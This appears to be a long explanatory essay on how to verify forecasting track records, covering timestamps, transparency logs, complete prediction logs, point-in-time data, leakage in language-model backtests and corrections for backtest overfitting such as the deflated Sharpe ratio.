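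A Bitcoin timestamp is less exact than one from a timestamping authority. The computer that makes a block also writes its time, and Bitcoin's rules let that time be wrong by an hour or two. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, Todd (2016) asked other developers to review a method for using these times as evidence. A two-hour error wouldn't matter for a forecast of next month's election, but it would make the timestamp useless for a forecast of a share price ten minutes ahead.

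### Transparency logs

A single root fixes a list as it stood at one moment. When the list keeps growing, readers also want evidence that the operator has only added entries, without removing or changing any. A transparency log provides this evidence with a consistency proof between an old root and a new one.

Suppose the log in the example published the root H(h₁₂, h₃) when it had three entries and another root when it had seven. The consistency proof consists of h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. The checker combines h₁₂ and h₃, which should give the old root. The checker then combines h₃ with h₄, h₁₂ with the result, and that result with h₅₆₇, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first three entries haven't changed, because the same h₁₂ and h₃ went into both calculations. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes.

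Laurie and colleagues designed their log for the certificates that identify websites, and its specification is experimental. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. A website's owner who watches the log can find a false certificate and complain, but logging doesn't prevent anyone from issuing one.

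A dishonest operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of the log and showing one to the fund's investors and the other to everybody else, with valid proofs for each. RFC 9162 therefore tells users to treat every log as a trusted third party. Readers can catch the operator by comparing roots, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove cheating. Saved roots also help date entries. A consistency proof establishes only the order of entries, and the times in the log come from the operator's clock, but anyone who saved last week's root knows that every entry it covers existed by then.

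Meiklejohn and colleagues propose the same protection for machine-learning models. Publishers would sign their model files and record the signatures in the log of Sigstore, an existing system for open-source software. People who download a model could then confirm that they received the same version as everyone else. Signing is rare at present, and fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, used its own signing feature. The paper also suggests that developers commit to their training data in a similar structure, so that they can later prove whether a particular item was included. This could help settle arguments about contamination, although it wouldn't show that the developers trained the model on those data and nothing else.

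### What a timestamp leaves open

In a talk at a Bitcoin workshop, Casatta (2016) said that a timestamp proves only that a message existed before some point in time. A file with a timestamp of 7 August existed by 7 August but may be years older. Haber and Stornetta likewise say that a timestamp is generally evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. This is usually enough for a forecast, since an earlier forecast would be no less impressive.

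A timestamp doesn't identify the author. RFC 3161 tokens omit the requester's name by design, and anyone who gets hold of a file can have it stamped, perhaps before the author does. If the fund signs its forecast and then has the signature stamped, it can show that it had endorsed the forecast by that date, but someone else may still have written it. A timestamp also doesn't show that the forecast is right, because it is issued regardless of the contents.

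A trusted timestamp doesn't show how many other files the author had stamped, which is its most serious gap for performance claims. Someone who predicts ten yes-or-no events can write 1,024 files, one for each combination of answers, get a free timestamp for each, and later reveal only the one that was entirely correct. The other 1,023 commitments look like random characters and can't be connected to the author. Putting all the files in one Merkle tree hides them even better, because the root is the same length for one file as for a million. Only a complete log of the forecaster's predictions rules this out.

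### Proving an earliest date

A trusted timestamp shows only the latest date at which something could have been created, so it can't prove that the thing is new. For example, a tester who writes new exam questions for a language model can't use a timestamp to show that the questions didn't exist when the model's training ended, because old questions can get a new timestamp.

Bayer and colleagues explain that to prove a document was created after a given moment, its author must include something nobody could have predicted before then. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block would work, as would the output of the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that issues a signed random number every minute. A file containing the number from noon can't have existed in that form before noon. If its author also gets the file timestamped at 12:30, that version must have been created between noon and 12:30.

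An author can paste today's number into a document from last year, so the earliest date applies to the file as a whole and not to the older text in it. The evidence is stronger when the contents depend on the number. If the tester uses the number to choose 500 questions from a pool of 10,000, the selection can't be older than the number, although the questions themselves can be.

### A study that combined the methods

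Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, used both kinds of evidence in an experiment on two OpenAI models. The models turned descriptions of psychological theories into small programs, and Panossian tested whether the programs would be more alike if the descriptions were written as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots, and a random bit decided which slot in each block got the instructions.

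An experimenter who knew those bits in advance could have adapted the analysis to them. Panossian therefore fixed the code, the criteria and the rules for failure first, in a package called the seal. An RFC 3161 authority stamped the seal at 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026, and Panossian also sent its hash to three OpenTimestamps calendars. The seal named a particular Beacon number that NIST didn't publish until 19:28. The first 16 bits of the following hash then decided the assignment:

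SHA-256(fixed label, hash of the seal, Beacon number)

The timestamp shows that the seal existed by a certain time, and the Beacon number shows that the assignment was made at least 1 hour and 54 minutes after that. Anyone can check this order without trusting Panossian, and the experiment's software would have stopped if the order had been wrong.

Panossian used two timestamping methods because they have different weaknesses. The RFC 3161 token was usable immediately but relies on one company's key. The OpenTimestamps proofs, which use Bitcoin, don't rely on that key but take longer. When Panossian checked, 71 of the study's 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached Bitcoin blocks, and the other 5 were from that day.

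The hypothesis failed, meeting only 19 of 108 criteria. It required both halves of the study to succeed, so the negative result of the first half was enough to reject it. Panossian had that result timestamped almost eight hours before analysing the second half. The timestamps also caused a small problem, because the software verified the same stored timestamps again before each of 1,280 runs and three of those checks timed out. The study therefore broke its own rule that every run should finish on the first attempt.

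Panossian states that the timestamps can't rule out that someone secretly queried the models outside the experiment's software, because the provider doesn't publicly sign its responses. A dishonest experimenter could have run trials in private and written the plan afterwards.

This was also Panossian's fourth seal. Panossian abandoned the first after a software error and the second after the computer went to sleep. Under the third, all 320 model responses were collected before the next command failed. Panossian reports computing no results from any of these attempts, and got a timestamp for a record of each failure before starting again. Panossian concedes, however, that experience from them could have shaped the final design. Readers have to take Panossian's word that there were only four seals, because the published timestamps would look the same if there had been a fifth.

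## What must a prediction log contain?

Panossian's readers could check four seals but couldn't rule out a fifth. An old story about a stockbroker shows how badly an unknown number of records can mislead. The broker writes to 1,024 strangers about a share, telling half of them that it will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The broker then drops the 512 who got the wrong call and splits the rest in the same way. The number of people who have seen only correct calls halves every week:

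1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has seen ten correct calls in a row. Someone guessing in a single log would do that only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so this person may well pay for the eleventh call, even though it is no better than a coin toss. Better timestamps wouldn't help, because every letter already has a genuine postmark.

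In *Betting On Math*, the mathematician Ellenberg found no evidence that anyone had really run this scam. The closest case was a 2008 television stunt with horse races. *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) points out that email would make the scam faster, because one message can hold all the predictions. In a legal version, investment companies often run many new funds in private, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the others. According to Ellenberg, the surviving funds then do about as well as the median fund.

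### One complete log

The remedy is to announce one log before its first entry, naming the forecaster, the questions the log will cover and the dates on which entries will appear. An investor who is later shown a different log can then ask what happened to the announced one.

A prediction log prevents selective reporting only if the forecaster can't easily acquire new names. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a forecasting contest that stores commitments and scores on a public blockchain. Anyone can register with a new address, and the limit of one forecast per round applies to each agent. One developer could therefore register 1,024 agents and advertise the best, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that nobody can selectively report the resulting track record.

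A fixed schedule and numbered entries reveal different kinds of omission. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of forecasts for an undersea volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon. The researchers seal each forecast in a numbered file and add its hash to a cumulative list on a public archive that preserves every earlier version. They promise to release all the forecasts, right or wrong. By 8 November 2026 the list had twelve hashes, numbered without a gap.

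The schedule was roughly monthly, yet no forecast appeared between 8 September and 1 November 2026. The files are numbered consecutively, so the numbering doesn't show the gap. The team's protocol also calls for a forecast when the models produce a confident one, so readers can't tell whether the team was late or the models produced no confident forecast. A stricter log would have an October entry, even if the entry was only "no forecast".

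Chaining the entries together exposes changes within the log. In *AuditWeave* (2026), a system for keeping audit evidence, each entry's hash depends on its position, its content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(n, entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If a forecaster deletes, inserts, edits or reorders entries, the hashes no longer match. But the forecaster could escape detection by rebuilding the whole chain, as with a Git history, or by cutting off the last few entries. *AuditWeave* is therefore too optimistic in presenting one file and a checking program as enough to detect tampering. The forecaster should also publish the newest hash, with a trusted timestamp, each time they issue a forecast.

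The log's rules must also specify the exact format that the software hashes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) rehashed stored descriptions of software without first stripping the white space, which the original program had stripped. This produced 34 false alarms out of 781.

Finally, the log needs a rule for missing forecasts, because a forecaster who can skip the hard weeks will look better. Suppose a log schedules 200 calls, and the forecaster makes 150 and gets 90 right. The hit rate is 60% of the calls made, 57.5% if each missing call counts as half right, like a coin toss, and 45% if each counts as wrong. Any of these rules can be reasonable if the forecaster announces it at the start. The market in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) pays nothing to forecasters who sit out a session, which makes sense when each session has its own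 payment. In a log that reports only an average over the forecasts made, sitting out carries no penalty. The rule should also cover commitments that the forecaster never opens, because otherwise the forecaster can hide wrong forecasts.

### One entry from issue to score

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting task by its target, its horizon or resolution rule, and the information available before the forecast. A log entry must record all three and identify the program that made the forecast. The table shows an entry, with shortened hashes, from a fictional fund that forecasts US employment figures.

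| Field | Entry 112 | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Log and number | US jobs log, 112 | A missing number reveals a deletion |
| Question | Did US nonfarm payroll employment rise in September 2017? | Fixes what the forecast is about |
| Resolution rule | The first official release decides, and later revisions don't count | Prevents arguments about the outcome |
| Forecast | 85% yes | Allows a score |
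| Horizon | 4 days, to the release on 6 October 2017 | Sets a deadline, and shorter horizons are usually easier |
| Time of issue | 2 October 2017, 09:00 UTC | Shows that the forecast came first |
| Model and code | Model 3.2, hash 71c0…; code, hash e5a9… | Ties the record to one version |
| Input data | Hash 4bd2… | Fixes what the model could have known |
| Previous entry | Hash 90fe… | Links the chain |
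| Amends | None | Keeps corrections visible |

The fund hashes the entry on 2 October and has the hash timestamped. On 4 October an analyst realises that the model doesn't account for hurricanes Harvey and Irma, which struck Texas and Florida in the preceding weeks. The fund can't change entry 112, so it adds entry 113, which lowers the probability to 60% and is marked as an amendment to entry 112. Under the rules the fund announced at the start, only scheduled forecasts count towards its main score.

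On 6 October the first release shows that employment fell by 33,000. The fund records the outcome, "no", as entry 114. Under the squared-error score that forecasting platforms commonly use, 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Entry 112 scores 0.85², or 0.72. The amended forecast would have scored 0.36.

The fund is fictional, but the employment figures are real. The next two releases showed increases of up to 38,000. If the resolution rule hadn't specified the first release, the fund could have waited, declared the answer "yes" and scored itself 0.02.

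Real logs often lack some of these fields. *AIMM* (2025), a system for detecting share-price manipulation, logs the time, the trading day, the share, the score, the label, the model version and a run number, and later matches them to outcomes. Its listed fields don't include a hash of the input data, so an outsider can't confirm which data the model used. Forecasts by or about language models need a more detailed version field. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends recording the exact model, the software around it, its tools, the judge and the computing budget.

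Amending a plan can also stop it from matching its hash. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that turns questions into database queries, hashed its test plans and added later changes below the original text. But in one plan it filled in a blank within the hashed text, so only the first saved version matches the hash. It also saved one plan for the first time together with its results, so readers have to trust its statement that the plan came first. The team disclosed both problems and intends to use an external registry in future.

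*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough system, MedLog, on four medical models in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. MedLog creates a record as soon as a call to the model begins, then adds the output, the outcome and any feedback. If the model crashes, the log still contains the failed call.

MedLog recorded the inputs to a model that warns of organ failure in a Swiss intensive care unit, and these records exposed a serious fault. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. The model was partly treating the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors weren't worried. A log with only scores and outcomes would have shown that the model missed these patients, but it wouldn't have shown why.

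### Point-in-time data

The fund's input file for entry 112 should contain the figures as they stood on 2 October 2017. These are called point-in-time data, and they are easy to lose because statistical agencies replace old figures with better ones.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has kept the old versions of economic series, called vintages, in its ALFRED database since 2006. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* illustrates this with the September 2017 employment figures. Setting the "as-of" date to 6 October 2017 shows a fall of 33,000, while setting it to 3 November shows an increase. Someone who tests a model today on the current figures would give it a number that nobody had in October 2017.

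Point-in-time data also have to preserve mistakes. The 6 January 2021 release of an index of economic policy uncertainty contained a false 300% spike, which the publisher corrected the next day. A model run on 6 January would have had the spike in its input data, so a faithful reconstruction has to include it.

The date of a vintage can be approximate. The St. Louis Fed uses the source's release date if it has one and otherwise the date from its data provider. If neither is available, it uses the day the series first appeared in its own database. That day may be later than the true release, so a model could receive data later than it would have at the time, but not earlier.

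Databases can preserve vintages by storing two times for every fact: the time it applies to (event time) and the time the database recorded it (recording time). *Deterministic Temporal Reconciliation for Effective-Dated Identity Lifecycle Events* (2026) traces the distinction to the computer scientists Snodgrass and Ahn. For the employment figures, the database would hold two rows with the same event time:

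| Event time | Value | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | −33,000 | 6 October 2017 | 3 November 2017 |
| September 2017 | An increase | 3 November 2017 | At the next revision |

A query for the database's contents on 15 October returns the first row. *TGMS* (2026), a database of this kind, has separate commands for recording a change in the world and correcting an error. If a company changes its chief executive, the old fact stays true for its period. If somebody entered the wrong name, the database marks the entry as replaced but keeps it. *post-graph-rag* (2026) adds that an auditor needs the recording time to reconstruct the answer a system would have given before a correction.

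The time a fact was recorded doesn't always show when outsiders could have known it. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fund manager whose appointment takes effect on 23 December but becomes public on the 25th, so a forecast made on the 24th can't use it. The date of a row's last update doesn't show when the information became available either, because it may have been public long before.

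AI systems often get these dates wrong. Bo and colleagues tested nine combinations of language models and software on 408 tasks in historical investment research, and audited 900 of the runs. Of the 380 audited runs that produced the right result, 193 (51%) had broken a point-in-time rule, for example by using a company's current industry classification instead of its old one. An auditor who compares only the final numbers would miss these violations, so the log should also identify the code that selected the data.

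### When the data cannot be kept

When a log cannot include the data, it can store a hash of the data and a reference to the original. A hospital may have to delete patient data, and a fund's licence may forbid it to copy a supplier's prices. MedLog, for example, can store references in place of clinical data. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026), a study of how later information leaks into historical tests, released hashes and settings but withheld private logs.

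The hash and the reference work best together. The reference shows where to find the data, and the hash would reveal whether the supplier has since changed it. Nobody can check the hash once the last copy of the data is gone, so where the law allows, the hospital or supplier could keep a copy that only an auditor can open. For short, guessable records, such as a patient's date of birth and diagnosis, the log needs a commitment instead of a plain hash.

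To save space, MedLog lets hospitals keep detailed traces for only a sample of calls. The log is still complete as long as it keeps a short record of every forecast.

### A ledger that kept its failures

In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) applied several of these requirements to a system that searches for profitable trading rules. A language model proposes each rule as a short structured description, and fixed code tests it. The system appends every proposal, refusal, crash and result to a hash-chained ledger, and a campaign stops if anyone has edited, removed or reordered an entry. The ledger therefore shows how many rules the system tried. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complained in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report this number for tests on past prices.

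The system divides past prices into a period for discovering rules, a later one for checking the best of them, and a final held-out period. Before it opens the data from the final period, it writes a permanent receipt. The candidate rule then gets one attempt, which counts even if the program crashes, so nobody can look at the result, adjust the rule and try again.

One campaign traded options on QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 share index. In its thirteenth run, the language model generated a strategy of selling certain options on Mondays and Tuesdays. The table shows the results, including the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the volatility of returns).

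| | Discovery | Second check | Final held-out period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

Anyone who had stopped after the second check would have reported the rule as an excellent strategy. In the final period, it still made a small profit and passed eight of nine tests, but it lost money in one half of the period, so the system rejected it.

The software had saved the campaign's frozen specification in a temporary folder, and the file was gone when Zhang wanted to open the final period. Zhang reconstructed the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places before going ahead. The system now stores the specification with the ledger.

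Most of the roughly two dozen campaigns found nothing that held up. Of 232 simple daily trading rules, four passed the discovery stage and none passed the next. Those four bought after both 20-day falls and 20-day rises, which suggests they were profiting from a rising market. Only one of 138 hypotheses about a Bitcoin prediction market passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

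Zhang reports that two findings met their preregistered standards: shares with more trading away from public exchanges tended to have lower returns afterwards, and the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. The second finding is weaker evidence because the hypothesis registered for that campaign was that sudden price moves would continue.

Outsiders have to ask Zhang, who built the system, for the full campaign records. The chain protects the entries in each ledger, but outsiders couldn't use it to discover a ledger that Zhang had never mentioned.

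### How long the log has to run

Suppose a forecaster makes up-or-down calls on events that are as likely to go one way as the other. A guesser would get 50% right, and the forecaster's true hit rate is 60%. To tell them apart, a tester chooses how often a guesser may pass by luck (here 5%) and how often the skilled forecaster should pass (here 80%, called the power of the test). The number of independent calls required is

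n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

On the bell curve, 5% of the area lies above 1.645 and 80% lies below 0.842. The forecaster passes with a hit rate of about 57% or more. At one call a week, a log would take almost three years to reach 153 calls, and at one a month it would take nearly 13 years.

| True hit rate | Independent calls needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
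| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 52% | 3,864 |

A forecaster who gives probabilities can need just as many forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to detect an advantage of 0.02 in squared-error score over market prices, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01. They assume evenly balanced questions and forecasts that differ from the market's by 15 percentage points.

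These numbers are valid only if the forecasts are independent, and overlapping forecasts are not. If a fund forecasts every day whether the market will be higher in 20 trading days, two consecutive forecasts share 19 of those days and will usually be right or wrong together. Forecasting daily therefore produces 20 times as many entries as forecasting every 20 days, but little extra evidence. Collecting 153 forecasts that don't overlap still takes 3,060 trading days, about 12 years.

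Forecasts made on the same day can also depend on each other. If they come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n forecasts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five shares a day and a correlation of 0.5, the forecaster would need 459 calls instead of 153. In the extreme case, the twelve forecasts for Axial Seamount all concern the same next eruption, so one eruption will settle them all.

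In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model score about 1,000 large US companies every trading day from April 2025, producing about 155,000 predictions by January 2026. The 20 highest-ranked shares beat a standard benchmark by 0.18% a day, which was 2.46 standard errors above zero. The test used one portfolio return per day, so it had fewer than 200 observations. With 155,000 independent observations, it could have detected a far smaller advantage. The advantage also shrank quickly when the portfolio included more shares, so it matters whether the researchers chose the number 20 before seeing the returns.

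Zhang's system accounts for dependence between trades by resampling whole weeks, so ten successful trades in the same week count as one good week. It draws weeks at random 2,000 times, recalculates the average profit each time, and requires the low end of the results to be above zero.

A longer log doesn't prevent the broker's trick. If someone secretly keeps 20 logs, each containing 153 coin tosses, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test.

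## Why is a backtest weaker evidence than a forecast logged in advance?

Logging enough forecasts to demonstrate modest skill can take years. A backtest, which tries a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are already known, can produce hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon. The developer picks a past date, gives the model only the information available then, and scores its forecasts immediately. The developer can run the same test on a new version the next day.

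When a forecaster logs a forecast in advance, nobody can leak the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. In a backtest, the outcome is already in newspapers, revised data series and perhaps the model's training data, and the developer has to keep it from influencing the predictions. A trusted timestamp doesn't rule out a leak, because it shows when the developer ran the test, not what information the model had.

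### Questions, searches and training data

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example of a question that reveals its own answer. The question, which could have been asked in 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 knows she didn't, so the question looks usable. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model with access to the test date can infer that the answer is "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions they could have resolved either way by the test date.

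Web searches can also reveal later events. Developers often let a model search the web but limit the results to pages dated before the forecast. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine probably ranked old pages by what people find important now.

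Often the leak is more direct, because website owners update pages without changing the date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran date-limited Google searches for 393 resolved questions and had a language model check about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. For example, a search for pages dated before November 2021 returned a database of missile launches that included launches from 2023.

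*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measured how leaks affect scores by recording search results while questions were open and repeating the same queries after the questions had resolved. Even with a date filter on, the later results from one search service, Exa, effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score (a squared-error measure where lower is better) of 0.224 with results recorded from another service, Tavily, while the questions were open. With date-filtered results retrieved after the questions had resolved, it scored 0.137 using Tavily and 0.080 using Exa. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so most of the model's apparent skill in the later tests came from leaks.

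The third route is the model's training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but the model may know about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 normally said that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, but few questions will have resolved since a new model's release.

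### Measuring the leak

The usual check for leakage through training compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, which the usual check would count as leakage. A model legitimately has more information about the period around its cutoff than about later months, and this alone can produce the difference in scores. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions can't distinguish this effect from leakage.

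They also give a simple model of how a partial memory helps. Suppose the honest forecast is h, the outcome Y is 1 or 0, and leakage pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)h + wY

The error shrinks from h − Y to (1 − w)(h − Y), so the Brier score improves by

(h − Y)² × w(2 − w)

If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. Giving the remembered outcome a weight of w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the error to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of what full memory (w = 1) would produce. The benefit is largest for surprising events, which best distinguish good forecasters.

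To estimate how much leakage inflates a backtest result, the tester needs a reference from outside the backtest. One option is the training cutoff, if the tester knows it accurately. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there indicates leakage. The other option is a control model that has no leakage in the period but whose knowledge fades in the same way. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 between the earlier and later questions and the control's by 0.02, the estimated inflation is 0.03. Adding this to a measured backtest score of 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.18.

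Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 of these documents. The leak made no difference on questions with no documents, but it improved the Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with one document and by 0.063 on questions with 64.

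The cutoff method found the planted leak at the right date but estimated the average inflation at 0.052, when it was actually 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to favor "no". This made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the jump at the cutoff larger. The method is therefore better for detecting leakage than for correcting a score.

The results for commercial models depended on which models they were compared with. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff, based on only 60 questions from before that date. A comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which could be chance. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but these tests could easily miss an effect smaller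 than 0.05 to 0.11. This is a serious limitation because the best and worst of the four models ranked in ForecastGym differed by only 0.027.

A poorly chosen control can also make a test wrongly suggest leakage. One model's estimated leakage was not significantly above zero with a well-matched control, but rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control. Readers of an adjusted score therefore need to know which control the tester used and whether the tester chose it before seeing the result.

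### Many strategies, one price history

Financial backtests can mislead even without a data leak. An analyst can try millions of trading rules on the same past prices, and the best of them will look good by luck, as will the best of many model versions. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of daily prices, an analyst should try no more than 45 variations. Beyond that, the best worthless rule will typically have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.

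Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent rules without skill would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratio estimates, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on the bell curve with area x to its left. The second step compares the observed ratio SR with this hurdle:

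DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns, s is their skewness (how lopsided they are), and k is their kurtosis (how common extreme returns are). Returns that follow the bell curve have an s of 0 and a k of 3.

Suppose the best of 100 rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,260 trading days, and its returns follow the bell curve.

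1. The daily ratio is 1.5/√252, or 0.0945.
2. The standard error √V is √((1 + 0.0945²/2)/1,259), or 0.0282.
3. For N = 100, the expression in square brackets is 2.53, so the hurdle is 0.0715 a day, or 1.13 a year.
4. The deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ[(0.0945 − 0.0715) × √1,259/1.002], or 0.79.

A rule whose true ratio only equalled the hurdle would therefore score below 1.5 about 79% of the time. Analysts usually want that figure to be at least 95%, which this rule would reach only if it were the best of 12 or fewer rules.

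| Rules tried | Annual hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The result depends on an honest count of the strategies tried, N. *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) takes N from a complete ledger like Zhang's instead of the author's estimate. When the test is short, an honest count can make the hurdle almost impossible to clear. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), 545 logged trials and 139 test days gave a hurdle of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close. The formula may be too strict there, because it treats all the trials as independent when many of the strategies are variations on one another.

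Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the analyst's method of choosing a rule. They divide the price history into equal blocks, pick the rule that performs best on half the blocks, and see how it ranks on the other half. They repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen rule ranks below the median on the half that wasn't used to choose it.

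The following example has three rules and four quarters, with each rule's profit in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −4 | −3 |
| B | −3 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An analyst can choose two of the four quarters in six ways. An analyst who chooses Q1 and Q2 picks rule A, which comes last in Q3 and Q4, and one who chooses Q3 and Q4 picks rule B, which comes last in Q1 and Q2. With the other four choices, the analyst picks rule C, which also wins in the remaining quarters. The probability of overfitting is therefore 2/6, or 33%.

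A real analysis would use more blocks, and 16 blocks give 12,870 splits. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen rules had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the data used to choose them, but 78% of them lost money on the other half. The probability of overfitting was 74%, above the paper's suggested 5% threshold for rejecting a model. To calculate this probability, an outsider needs the returns of every rule the analyst tried, not just those of the winning rule. Even when the probability is low, the winning rule can lose money if all the rules tried were bad.

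AI systems that search for trading rules and judge their own results may make this worse. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four such systems simulated data with nothing to predict. All four reported beating the benchmark more often than a conventional statistical test did. Telling them to use a 5% significance level reduced the false alarms but also made the three commercial systems miss more real effects.

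### The case for backtests

Despite these problems, relying only on live tests would slow research down. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that developers often wait weeks or months for an outcome, and that scores from different periods aren't comparable because the questions differ. Old questions also become unusable for new models, whose training data may include the outcomes. Similarly, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that nobody can rerun a day of live trading with a different model.

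Developers can prevent most leaks from searches by having the model search a frozen collection of documents, released in date order. *FutureSim* (2026) tests models on 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. Each model moves through the period day by day and can read only news articles published by the simulated date. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the models in *FutureSim* have no internet access, so they can't find pages updated later.

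The order of search results can still leak information. An earlier collection, Bench to the Future, used live Google searches to rank its stored pages, so a page that became important later could rank higher. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking about 20 million archived news pages using only word statistics from before the forecast date.

A frozen collection can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model can't find information that nobody collected. In ForecastGym, every model using the recorded search results did worse than the prediction market. Tao and colleagues had a language model diagnose the cases with the largest gaps, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading.

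Wang and colleagues therefore add live web pages after using a language model, which isn't shown the question, to check each one for later information. This model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the first check had passed but that seemed to reveal later information. The rate is low, but a forecasting model that reads dozens of pages per question could still come across one.

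Freezing the documents a model can search doesn't remove outcomes from the model's memory. Wang and colleagues set their forecast date, 1 July 2026, after the models' training cutoffs, but most of the models fail the stricter rule that a model must be released before the forecast date. Without searches, even the best model did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that the models hadn't memorised many outcomes. Frozen documents also don't stop a developer from trying 100 sets of instructions on the same questions and reporting the best score.

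### Do backtests and live results agree?

Most of the direct evidence comes from finance. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 trading strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in the backtest. Banks presumably promote the strategies with the best backtests, so some fall was likely even if every backtest was free of leaks.

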